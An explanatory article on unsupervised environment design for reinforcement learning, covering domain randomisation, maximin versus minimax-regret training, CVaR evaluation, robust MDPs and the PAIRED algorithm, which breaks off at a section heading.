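# Unsupervised Environment Design: Training Robust Reinforcement Learning Agents for High-Risk Settings

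## What problem is unsupervised environment design meant to solve?

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods that automatically choose the environments in which a reinforcement learning agent trains. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn reward. The aim of UED is to train an agent that can cope with situations nobody prepared it for. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed the idea under that name in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Most experiments since then have used mazes, grid worlds, racing tracks and simulated walkers, though the researchers usually have robots, vehicles and other physical machines in mind.

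### A robot in a maze

Take a small robot that has to reach a goal in a maze. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action: turn left, turn right or go forward. Its rule for picking actions is the policy, written π, and in current work the policy is nearly always a neural network. Suppose that reaching the goal pays a reward of 1 and everything else pays nothing. The return of one attempt, or episode, is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

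U(π) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a robot that gets to the goal after 20 steps has a return of about 0.82, and one that needs 100 steps has about 0.37. Maximising the return therefore favours short routes as well as success. Training begins with a more or less random policy, runs a great many episodes, and adjusts the network so that actions which led to high returns become more likely.

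The robot sees only a few cells of the maze in front of it, a limitation called partial observation. Two different corridors can look exactly alike, so a good policy has to keep track of where the robot has been. Dennis and colleagues gave their maze agents a small field of view and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) moved closer to real robotics with simulated robots that steer through continuous space using only laser range readings, their own speed and the direction of the goal.

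Training of this kind can take hundreds of millions of steps, and a real robot would hit walls during many of them. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) cites cost and safety as the reasons researchers usually train a policy in a simulator before using it in the real world. The policy therefore learns only from what the simulator happens to contain.

### What goes wrong with narrow training

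A policy that seems fully trained can fail after small changes to its environment. *Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) lists a different maze size, a different game background and moved obstacles among the changes that agents often fail to handle.

An agent can need thousands of training environments before it stops depending on the particular ones it practised in. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates in practically unlimited supply. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the set. With small sets, the agents overfitted strongly in almost every game, doing far better on the training levels than on new ones, and closing the gap required as many as 10,000 levels. The team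 also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly the way the classic Atari benchmark works. These agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the order became random, they proved to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. An earlier experiment with a single game, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found noticeable overfitting even with 16,000 training levels. The best agents in that experiment met a new level in every episode.

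Besides memorising layouts, agents can learn shortcuts that work only in the training environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) tested trained agents on changed versions of Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle without tracking the ball. That shortcut fails when the opponent is frozen after hitting the ball, a change that should make the game easier if anything. The paper also compared agents with people on one changed version of each of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original, people did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. The most robust standard deep learning agent lost more than half its score in 10 of them.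 The changed games were no harder for people, so greater difficulty cannot explain the agents' drop.

### Why this matters most where mistakes are costly

Failure in an unfamiliar situation matters more for a delivery robot or a car than for a game agent, and UED's advocates argue for it on the basis of such high-risk uses. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) claim at the outset that agents need "a high level of robustness to unfamiliar scenarios" before anyone can deploy them in high-risk settings, and they present UED as one promising way to achieve it. They state this as a premise and do not argue for it at length. Their experiments test whether UED makes agents more robust in grid worlds and a survival game, but not how much robustness a high-risk application would need.

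Dennis and colleagues write that many of the risks of AI systems come from a system "acting unexpectedly in a situation the designer had not considered". They hope that the challenging environments UED generates automatically will reveal such cases before deployment. Developers could then use a level that defeats the agent both to train it and to identify a weakness.

However, a UED method can only vary what its simulator has settings for. It can find a combination of walls that its designer never imagined, but it cannot find a wet floor if the simulator has no setting for one.

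Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add two practical reasons for making policies robust before deployment. Current algorithms often can't learn missing skills safely or quickly enough after deployment. High-stakes uses will also probably require someone to verify or audit the policy, which is expensive, and a policy that keeps changing would need a new audit after every change. Their examples are driving, where developers may be able to train only in certain cities or weather, and medicine, where every new patient responds to treatment slightly differently. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, likewise names autonomous vehicles and robotics as areas where safety depends on handling unseen scenarios.

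### Levels, level spaces and the UPOMDP

A method that chooses environments automatically needs a precise description of its options. A level is one fully specified environment configuration, such as a maze with its walls, start and goal in definite places. The level space is the set of all levels that the simulator's free parameters can express. It can be very large even for small mazes. If each cell of a ten-by-ten grid can be either wall or floor, there are 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10³⁰, not counting the placement of the start and goal.

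Level spaces can consist of terrain instead of mazes. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) describes terrain for four-legged robots with eight numbers between 0 and 1, which set the slope's steepness, stair height and width, bump size and spacing, gap width, and block height and size.

Dennis and colleagues combine the level space with the rest of the problem in a single object, the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. It is the tuple

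M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | the set of actions | turn left, turn right, go forward |
| O | the set of observations | the possible views of the cells ahead |
| Θ | the possible settings of the free parameters | every placement of walls, start and goal |
| S | the set of states | where the robot is, which way it faces, where the walls are |
| T | the transition function: the probability of each next state, given the state, the action and the parameters | going forward moves the robot one cell, unless a wall blocks it |
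| I | the observation function, from states to observations | cuts the robot's small view out of the full map |
| R | the reward function | 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere |
| γ | the discount factor | 0.99 |

Without Θ, this is a POMDP, the standard model of a task with partial observation. It is "underspecified" because the value of the parameters is left open. Choosing a value θ from Θ gives an ordinary POMDP, such as one particular maze. The original definition also allows the parameters to change at every time step, so a setting can be a sequence of values. Dennis and colleagues use this to apply extra forces to a simulated robot's joints while it moves. In most work on UED, θ stays the same throughout an episode, so each θ is one level and Θ is the level space. Monette and colleagues instead write 𝓛 for the level space, and they add a function that gives the starting state for each level.

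### Proposing, training, proposing again

A UED method is then a function that takes in the agent's current policy and puts out a probability distribution over levels:

Λ : Π → Δ(Θᵀ)

Π is the set of possible policies, Θᵀ is the set of parameter sequences over T time steps, and Δ(Θᵀ) is the set of probability distributions over those sequences. With fixed levels, Δ(Θᵀ) becomes Δ(Θ). The teacher is the part of the system that computes Λ. Because the policy is an input to Λ, the distribution can change as the agent improves.

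Training starts from a random policy and runs in a loop. The teacher proposes a batch of levels, the agent trains on them, and the teacher proposes new levels for the updated policy, until the policy stops changing or the computing budget runs out. For the maze robot, a sensible teacher might begin with an almost empty room and the goal three cells away. Once the robot reaches the goal every time, it learns nothing more from such levels, so the teacher adds a wall, then a few walls, then dead ends. UED methods differ mainly in how they choose levels. Many use regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets.

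"Unsupervised" here means that a person no longer specifies the distribution of levels, or how often each kind should come up. The person still builds the simulator, writes the reward function and decides which parameters are free. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. Its developers can easily say that objects may lie anywhere in the bin, including on top of one another, but they may not know which arrangements are typical, and listing every awkward case could be impossible. Dennis and colleagues concede that UED may be unnecessary in a game, where the designer can describe the test conditions accurately.

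Designers also use their judgement to set the parameter ranges. Gilewicz and colleagues chose their terrain ranges using one robot, so that random terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for it. With the best training method, that robot crossed 43% of random full-difficulty terrains. Three of the other four robots crossed no more than 5% with any method, even though the terrain was scaled to their size. A level space that suits one robot can be nearly useless for another, and a teacher cannot fix that by choosing levels within it.

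### Why varied training should help

One argument is coverage. If a certain kind of junction appears in one maze in a thousand, a designer who draws fifty mazes by hand will probably leave it out, while an agent that trains on a million mazes will meet it about a thousand times. This works only if the level space contains the situations the agent will face later, or very similar ones, and the teacher proposes them often enough for the agent to learn from them.

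Variation can also remove shortcuts, but only if it changes the features they depend on. An agent that reads the ball's position off the opponent's paddle could no longer rely on this if the opponent behaved differently from one episode to the next. But suppose the goal sits in the top right corner of every training maze. Even a million different wall layouts won't stop the robot from learning "go to the top right", because that rule earns full reward in all of them. The designer has to realize that the goal's position must also be a free parameter. Blüml and colleagues point out that earlier work had found agents that learned the wrong goals in procedurally generated games.

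A level's difficulty also matters. A robot learns little from a level if it never reaches the goal, because it gets no reward to learn from, or if it always does, because it has little left to improve. Rutherford and colleagues therefore rank levels by p(1−p), where p is the solve rate, the fraction of attempts in which the agent succeeds. The formula multiplies the chance of a success to learn from by the room for improvement. It gives 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time, 0.09 at a solve rate of 90%, and zero for levels that it always or never solves. This ranking assumes that skills from half-mastered levels carry over to harder ones, so that the agent can progress to them, and that the teacher can estimate p without using too much of the computing budget.

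Some evidence suggests that difficulty matters even when no teacher adapts it. Cobbe and colleagues found that in many of their games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels improved agents' performance *on the training levels*, the opposite of the usual pattern in machine learning. They attributed this to the mix of easy and hard levels in a large set, which acts as an accidental curriculum. Gilewicz and colleagues found that, when tested on moderately rough ground, four of their five robots did better after training on random but gentle terrain than after training on the full range. So an advantage over fully random training does not by itself show that an adaptive teacher helps, because a gentler mix of levels might have done as well.

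### The baseline: domain randomisation

Random training of this sort has a name, domain randomisation, and it is the method that every UED algorithm has to beat. It draws levels from a fixed distribution, whatever the agent can already do. In the notation above,

Λᴰᴿ(π) = 𝒰(Θᵀ),

where 𝒰 is the uniform distribution. The policy π appears on the left and has no influence on the right. Monette and colleagues call domain randomisation the simplest UED method.

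Domain randomization became well known through robotics. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) trained a network only on simulated images to locate objects on a real table from a single camera picture. The textures, lights, camera position, clutter and image noise varied in every training sample. The simulated tables did not have to look real, so long as they varied enough for the network to generalise to a real one. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the underlying hypothesis as P_DR(φ_real) > 0, where φ_real stands for the parameters of the real world. This means the real world has to be among the environments the randomiser could produce. The same paper notes that nobody knows in advance which randomisation will work for a given task, so engineers adjust the settings after seeing how the policy performs in reality.

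Even when a random generator can produce a useful level, the probability may be far too small. A straight corridor six cells long and one cell wide, with walls along both sides, needs six particular cells to be floor and twelve to be wall. If a coin flip decides each cell, the chance of finding that corridor at a given spot is 1 in 2¹⁸, or about 1 in 260,000. Random walls mostly produce scattered clutter, which a robot can cross by heading roughly towards the goal. Jiang says more generally that the larger the design space, the less likely a random draw is to hit the instances that are useful for learning. He adds that any fixed distribution over levels is an arbitrary assumption about the world.

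Monette and colleagues report that domain randomisation can keep up with adaptive methods in small, simple level spaces but falls behind as environments become more complex.

### How researchers measure robustness

The usual test is zero-shot transfer, which means running the trained policy on new levels without further training. Kirk and colleagues define it using a training set and a test set of levels, and score the policy by its expected return on the test set. The policy may use its memory within an episode, so a robot is allowed to explore a new maze and remember the dead ends. Some researchers also report the generalisation gap, the average training return minus the average test return. The gap is a poor measure on its own, because a robot that moves at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero.

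The meaning of a zero-shot score depends on the test levels. Dennis and colleagues used six. Two only changed the number of blocks, and a third had four plain rooms. The other three, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, were large structures that a person had designed to be hard. Each method had five training runs, with ten attempts per run. Agents trained with domain randomisation never solved Labyrinth or Maze, while agents trained with Dennis and colleagues' own adaptive method solved them in 40% and 18% of attempts. The adaptive method was clearly better on these two mazes, but its agents still failed more than half of their attempts on each, which would be unacceptable in any setting where failure has serious consequences.

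Rutherford and colleagues object to relying on such hand-made tests. The choice of levels is arbitrary, so a good score on them need not reflect performance in general. A handful of mazes also cannot test UED's central claim, which is about the worst cases that are still solvable. They propose measuring conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here means the agent's average success on the levels where it does worst. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and select the α% with the lowest success. They then run the agent again on just those levels and report the average from the new runs, so that bad luck in the first round doesn't count against the agent.

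For example, with two robots, ten levels and α set to 20%, the two worst levels count.

- Robot A always solves eight of the levels, solves the ninth 60% of the time and the tenth 20% of the time. Its average success is 88%. Its CVaR is the mean of 60% and 20%, which is 40%.
- Robot B solves eight levels 90% of the time and the other two 80% of the time. Its average is also 88%, but its CVaR is 80%.

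The robots look equal on average, but someone who has to send one of them into an unknown building would want robot B. Rutherford and colleagues saw the same pattern in their navigation experiments with a single robot, where the training methods had similar success rates over all levels but differed on the worst ones.

The levels must be solvable because a maze with a walled-in goal would push every agent's score towards zero. A simple path search can check this in a grid, but for a robot on rough ground there may be no easy way to tell whether a slope is impossible or the policy is just not good enough yet. CVaR also uses levels from the simulator's own generator. Researchers can use it to measure how an agent handles rare and awkward levels within the generator's range, but they need another source of test levels for anything outside it.

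## Why train against the largest regret rather than the average or the lowest score?

A teacher that chooses among 10³⁰ mazes has to decide which ones matter, but nobody knows how likely the robot is to meet each one after training. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance, meaning that the decision-maker can list the possible situations but has no probabilities for them. In UED, the options are policies and the situations are levels. Dennis and colleagues matched three classical rules for such decisions to three ways of training an agent, and they argue for regret by comparing the three.

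### Three rules for deciding under ignorance

Under the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace, levels are treated as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The best policy is then the one with the highest average return, and domain randomisation trains an agent for this average. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomisation as a teacher whose utility is the same for every level.

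Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, ignores averages. Write U^θ(π) for the return of policy π on level θ. The rule finds each policy's lowest return over all levels and chooses the policy for which that number is highest:

max_π min_θ U^θ(π)

When training against the lowest score, the teacher is an adversary that always presents the level where the agent scores lowest. Reinforcement learning papers usually call this minimax training, a name that is easy to confuse with minimax regret.

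Minimax regret comes from another statistician, Leonard Savage, and compares a policy with what was possible on the same level:

Regret(π, θ) = max_π′ U^θ(π′) − U^θ(π)

If the best policy for a maze earns 0.82 and the robot earns 0.37, its regret there is 0.45. The rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest,

min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ),

and the matching teacher presents the level where the agent's regret is largest.

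### Why the lowest score leads to unsolvable levels

Suppose the simulator lets the teacher surround the goal with walls. Every policy earns 0 on such a level, so every policy has the same lowest return. Maximin therefore rates a robot that reaches the goal in every solvable maze no higher than one that spins in place. A teacher rewarded for low returns can't do better than to block the goal, and the robot learns nothing from those levels.

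Regret removes this incentive. When the goal is walled in, the robot and the best policy both earn 0, so the regret is 0 − 0 = 0. If the robot fails in a maze where the best policy earns 0.82, the regret is 0.82. The teacher therefore has to look for mazes that some policy can solve but the robot doesn't.

The subtraction also cancels anything else a level adds to or takes from every policy's return. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) makes this point about planning problems, where some costs depend on how the future turns out but not on the decision. Those costs can affect which decision is chosen under a rule based only on the highest total cost. In a simulation of random problems with two scenarios, the regret rule had the lower expected cost.

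The problem with maximin also shows up in practice. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) shows a maze from a trained minimax adversary in which the agent cannot reach the goal. Dennis and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Their adversary applied extra torques to the robot's joints, and its maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. Once it reached full strength, the minimax adversary held the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training, while an adversary trained on an estimate of regret, as in their PAIRED algorithm, kept the task feasible. In the maze tests, minimax agents solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze, little better than agents trained on random levels, which solved neither.

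### Two payoff tables

Dennis and colleagues give a small example in the appendix to their paper where the best policy under maximin is one that always fails. In this example, successes score from 75 to 100 and failures from −1 to 0.

| Policy | Return on θ₁ | Return on θ₂ | Average | Lowest return | Regret on θ₁ | Regret on θ₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
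| B | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A is like a robot that stays where it is, and B is like one that sets off for the goal and loses a point if there is no way through. Neither can succeed on θ₂. Maximin picks A because A's lowest return is 0 and B's is −1, even though A earns 100 points less than B on θ₁. The best available returns are 100 on θ₁ and 0 on θ₂, so A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1. Minimax regret therefore picks B, and would pick A only if B's return on θ₂ were below −100.

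The average also picks B here. It goes wrong in the second example, which has five levels and six policies.

| Policy | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | θ₅ | Average | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
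| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Policy A always succeeds, with a modest score. Policies B to F each fail on one level and score higher than A on the other four. They all have a higher average than A, but maximin and minimax regret both select A. Minimax regret is the only one of the three rules that selects the policy that succeeds wherever possible in both tables.

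Policy A would not have the highest average even if the five levels had other probabilities. If level i has probability qᵢ, the policy that fails on it averages 100(1 − qᵢ). The mean of these five averages is 80 whatever the probabilities are, so at least one of the five policies averages 80 or more and beats A.

The reward function could give failure a lower score, but the penalty needed to make A the best on average depends on how common the troublesome level is. With five equally likely levels, any failure score below −25 is enough. If the troublesome level comes up once in a thousand episodes, the score has to be below −24,900. A designer who doesn't know the frequencies can't tell which penalty is enough.

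The example also assumes that each policy behaves the same way every time. Suppose a robot instead picks one of B to F at random at the start of each attempt. It averages 80 on every level, so its largest regret is 20 and its lowest expected return is 80. All three rules now rank this robot above one that never fails, even though it fails one attempt in five. This matters in practice because policies in deep reinforcement learning usually choose their actions with some randomness.

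### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues formalise the lesson of the tables in their first theorem, which has three conditions. First, every achievable return counts either as a failure, between F_min and F_max, or as a success, between S_min and S_max, and every success scores higher than every failure. Second, the gap between the worst success and the best failure, C = S_min − F_max, is larger than both the spread of the successes (S_max − S_min) and the spread of the failures (F_max − F_min). Third, a single policy π* succeeds on every level where success is possible. Under these conditions, any policy that minimises the largest regret also succeeds on all those levels.

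The condition on the spreads means, roughly, that the difference between a poor success and an excellent one must always matter less than the difference between succeeding and failing. In the second table, successes differ by at most 25 points, and the gap between successes and failures is 75.

On a solvable level, both π* and the best policy succeed, so the regret of π* is at most the spread of the successes, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level, both fail, so the regret is at most the spread of the failures, which is also less than C. The largest regret of π* is therefore below C, and the minimax regret policy's largest regret is no higher. Since a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, the minimax regret policy cannot fail on any solvable level.

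### Where the guarantee stops

Even the usual maze reward breaks the condition on the spreads. In the grid mazes of Dennis and colleagues, a robot that reaches the goal after M of T permitted steps earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T. The reward for success therefore ranges from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only 0.1. Discounting widens the spread.

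When faster success earns more reward, minimax regret can choose a policy that fails on hard levels. Imagine an easy maze where the best return is 0.9 and a hard one where it is 0.2. A careful robot explores thoroughly and earns 0.5 in the easy maze and 0.2 in the hard one. A hasty robot earns 0.9 in the easy maze but fails in the hard one and earns 0. The careful robot's largest regret is 0.4 and the hasty robot's is 0.2, so minimax regret picks the hasty robot, even though the careful one solves both mazes. A designer could prevent this by giving nearly the same reward for every success, but the robot would then have less incentive to be quick.

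Sometimes no single policy can succeed everywhere. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors, and opening either door locks the other. A robot that always opens the same door fails whenever the goal is behind the other one. Choosing at random halves the largest regret but can't remove the rest, which researchers call irreducible regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the guarantee as the ability to solve all solvable levels at equilibrium, provided the reward conditions hold. The guarantee also requires π* to exist, which it doesn't in the two-door example because each level is solvable but no policy solves both.

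The theorem does not apply when outcomes are graded and no line separates success from failure. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tested such cases in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. Their Lava World is a small platform surrounded by lava, with a goal that the agent cannot see. The agent loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. The minimax adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time, and the agent learned to jump in immediately because it would lose more than 15 points in a full search. Training on random goals led to the same behaviour because most of them were in the lava. The regret adversary mostly chose reachable goals, but the agent's lowest score over those goals was still lower than it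 could have been.

Lanier and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pushed three simulated walking robots with random forces, using three definitions of a feasible level for each robot. Regret training did well in two of the nine settings, but in the others it did poorly on at least one feasible level. They approximated the equilibrium of each game, so the differences should reflect the objectives more than the quality of training. However, they scored every method by its lowest return on feasible levels, which is the quantity their own method optimises. Their results show that minimising the largest regret and maximising the lowest score are different goals, and a designer still has to choose between them.

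A policy can also have small regrets and still do something terrible. Suppose a delivery vehicle could use either a bold policy, which scores 100 on dry roads and 25 on ice, where it sometimes skids, or a cautious one, which scores 60 on both. If no other policy beats 100 on dry roads or 60 on ice, the cautious policy's largest regret is 40 and the bold one's is 35, so minimax regret picks the bold policy. That may be reasonable if a skid means a dented bumper, but not if it means an injured pedestrian. The choice depends only on the scores, so minimax regret protects people only if the rewards reflect how bad the harm is. It still has an advantage over averaging here, because any score below 20 for the bold policy on ice would reverse the choice, however rare ice is.

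If every available policy crashes on the same level, each has zero regret there, so that level does not affect the choice of policy. If the vehicle could refuse to set off, refusing would be the best policy on that level and driving would have a large regret.

Under Savage's minimax regret rule, the choice between two policies can depend on which other policies are in the comparison. Suppose policy P scores 8 and 2 on two levels and policy Q scores 4 and 5. Their largest regrets are 3 and 4, so the rule picks P. Now add a policy R that scores 0 and 9. The best return on the second level rises to 9, so P's largest regret becomes 7, Q's stays at 4 and R's is 8. The rule now picks Q, although nothing about P or Q has changed. Maximin would have picked Q both times. This is a long-standing objection to Savage's rule, and it matters for UED because a training algorithm has to estimate the best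 return from the policies it can find.

### Which rankings can a teacher express?

The three rules are only a small selection. A designer could also rank policies by CVaR, for example. Dennis and colleagues asked which rankings UED can express in principle. They ranked policies by their average return under the teacher's distribution Λ(π), which can differ from one policy to the next:

V^Λ(π) = E_{θ∼Λ(π)} [U^θ(π)]

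The answer depends on total domination. Policy B totally dominates policy A if B's lowest return on any level is higher than A's highest. A ranking of policies respects total domination if it places B above A whenever B totally dominates A. Dennis and colleagues proved that, for deterministic policies in a finite UPOMDP, a ranking has a matching Λ exactly when it respects total domination and treats two policies as equal whenever both earn the same fixed return on every level.

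Moving probability between a policy's best and worst levels can give it any average between its highest and lowest returns. Starting from the lowest-ranked policy, we can therefore give each policy a slightly higher average than the one before. This fails only if some policy's best return is below the worst return of a policy ranked beneath it, which cannot happen if the ranking respects total domination. (Policies whose ranges only just touch need separate treatment.) In the first payoff table, A always averages 0, while B can average anything from −1 to 100. Putting all the weight on θ₂ gives B an average of −1, which ranks it below A, as maximin does. Equal weights give B an average of 49.5, which ranks it above A, as minimax regret does.

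Total domination is a very weak requirement, so the theorem allows foolish rankings as well as sensible ones. It shows that UED is a general framework but gives no reason to prefer regret. One reviewer of the paper found the theory's contribution unclear, while another thought its link to decision theory was clear and valuable. The theorem also doesn't address learning, since a distribution that ranks finished policies correctly may contain no level from which an unfinished policy could improve.

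### Robust control and the charge of over-caution

Engineers were using maximin long before UED. In robust control, they design a controller for a machine whose mass, friction or other properties they know only within certain bounds, and they require it to work anywhere within those bounds. Robust Markov decision processes apply the same idea to decisions over many steps when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes a designer who collects all the plausible transition models in an uncertainty set 𝒫 and then solves

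sup_π inf_{P∈𝒫} R(π, P),

where R is the expected discounted return. This amounts to a game in which the designer commits to a policy and an adversary, often called Nature, then picks the most damaging model in the set.

This approach is attractive because it guarantees a minimum return. If the designer builds 𝒫 from data so that it contains the true model with 95% probability, then with at least 95% probability the policy's real expected return is no lower than the calculated worst case. A bound on regret gives no such guarantee, because a policy with a regret of at most 10 is within 10 points of the best possible return, which may itself be very low.

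Adversarial disturbance training is a learned version of the same game. In the form Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a second network applies forces to the robot to reduce its reward. In later work, the adversary can change the physics, disturb the robot's actions or corrupt its observations. Lanier and colleagues point out that all these methods depend on someone setting sensible limits on the adversary. If the limits are too narrow, the robot stays vulnerable to ordinary conditions outside them, and if they are too wide, it becomes too cautious.

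Critics also object to how robust planning constructs the worst case. Finding the worst case is computationally intractable for general uncertainty sets, so researchers usually let the adversary choose separately for each state, or for each state and action. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the state-and-action version can make policies overly conservative. When the choices are separate, the adversary can make everything go wrong at once. If a drone passes ten places and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of a strong headwind, the chance of meeting all ten headwinds is about one in ten trillion, yet a robust planner may prepare for that flight.

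Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, address this by limiting the number of states in which the model may deviate from its normal values, so the planner prepares for a few headwinds at a time. However, this limit makes planning computationally harder. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) shows that finding the best deterministic policy can be intractable even with two stages and a single reward that may deviate.

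Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object to treating the environment as an adversary, since the wind is not trying to make a drone fail. They also show how maximin can produce ties. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions, one of which is always twice as likely as the other to lead to a rewarding state. The uncertainty set includes the possibility that both probabilities are zero, so every policy has a worst case of zero and maximin cannot separate them. They keep maximin but add a tie-break. Among the policies with the best worst case, they choose one for which no alternative does at least as well under every possible set of probabilities and better under at least one. This selects the more promising action without lowering the guaranteed minimum.

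Maximin can cope with unsolvable levels if the adversary has to avoid them. Lanier and colleagues describe a robot that must fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. Under ordinary maximin, the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, and the robot never tries to fetch it because a failed attempt loses points. They therefore penalise the adversary heavily for any level on which even a specially trained agent cannot reach a set score. The adversary then puts the bowl in the awkward but accessible middle cabinet, and the robot's best policy is always to try. Like regret, this method needs an estimate of the best achievable return on each level, but someone must also choose the threshold score.

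Planning researchers had proposed regret as a less cautious alternative to maximin well before UED. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) did so for problems with uncertain rewards. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) recommends it for safety-critical work such as medical decisions, where regulators must examine a policy before anyone uses it. If no treatment helps a certain kind of patient, that patient's poor outcome may determine the whole policy under maximin. Minimax regret gives weight to the patients whom a different treatment would have helped.

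## Can another learning system design the training environments?

To find the levels with the largest regret, a teacher needs the best possible return on each level, which is usually unknown. Training an agent to perfection on every candidate level would reveal it, but would take far too much computation. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020 along with the idea of UED, trains a second agent alongside the first and uses the second agent's return in place of the best possible one. A third network learns to build the levels.

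### One round of PAIRED

The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to end up with. The antagonist is another agent of the same kind, which starts from different random weights and trains on the same levels. The adversary is the teacher, a neural network with its own policy, whose actions place objects instead of moving a robot.

In the maze experiments, the adversary saw the whole grid, which had 169 free tiles. Its first action placed the robot, its second placed the goal, and each of the next 50 placed a wall block. A block placed on an occupied tile had no effect, so the adversary could also build sparse mazes.

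A round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

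Neither student can affect the other's return in a given maze, so each does best by raising its own. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) accordingly describes PAIRED as a game in which both students maximise their own returns and only the teacher maximises regret. In practice, Dennis and colleagues found that students learned more complex behaviour from the ordinary maze reward than from a regret reward, probably because regret also fluctuates with the other agent's luck. However, their main transfer results came from agents trained on regret.

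Using the antagonist's best attempt helps when the two students are equally good. Suppose each student solves a maze half the time, earns a return of 1 for each success, and gets four attempts. The antagonist will succeed at least once in 15 cases out of 16, so the estimated regret averages about 0.44. If a better policy could solve the maze every time, this is close to the true regret of 0.5. But if a coin flip in the maze decided the outcome, no policy could succeed more than half the time. The true regret would then be 0, and the adversary would still receive an average reward of about 0.44 because of luck.

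### Why the easiest failure pays most

One might expect the adversary to go straight for the hardest maze that the antagonist can solve. Dennis and colleagues point out that the incentive can run the other way if quick solutions earn more. With their maze reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T and a limit of 250 steps, the payments would look like this:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Adversary's reward |
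|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, both need 10 steps | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Short detour, antagonist needs 20 steps, protagonist fails | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Labyrinth, antagonist needs 150 steps, protagonist fails | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary gets the most reward from the short detour. Once the protagonist learns to take it, that reward disappears and the adversary has to find a harder environment. Difficulty therefore rises with the protagonist's skill, without a hand-written schedule.

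Minimax regret is guaranteed to succeed on every solvable level only if the speed bonus is limited. When every failure earns 0, the slowest success must earn more than half as much as the fastest. Under this limit, if the antagonist solves both an easy maze and a hard one and the protagonist fails both, the adversary can still earn more from the easy maze, but less than twice as much. The speed bonus in the maze reward used here exceeds this limit. A larger bonus increases the adversary's incentive to start with easy mazes, but it can void the guarantee.

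### What the equilibrium theorem promises

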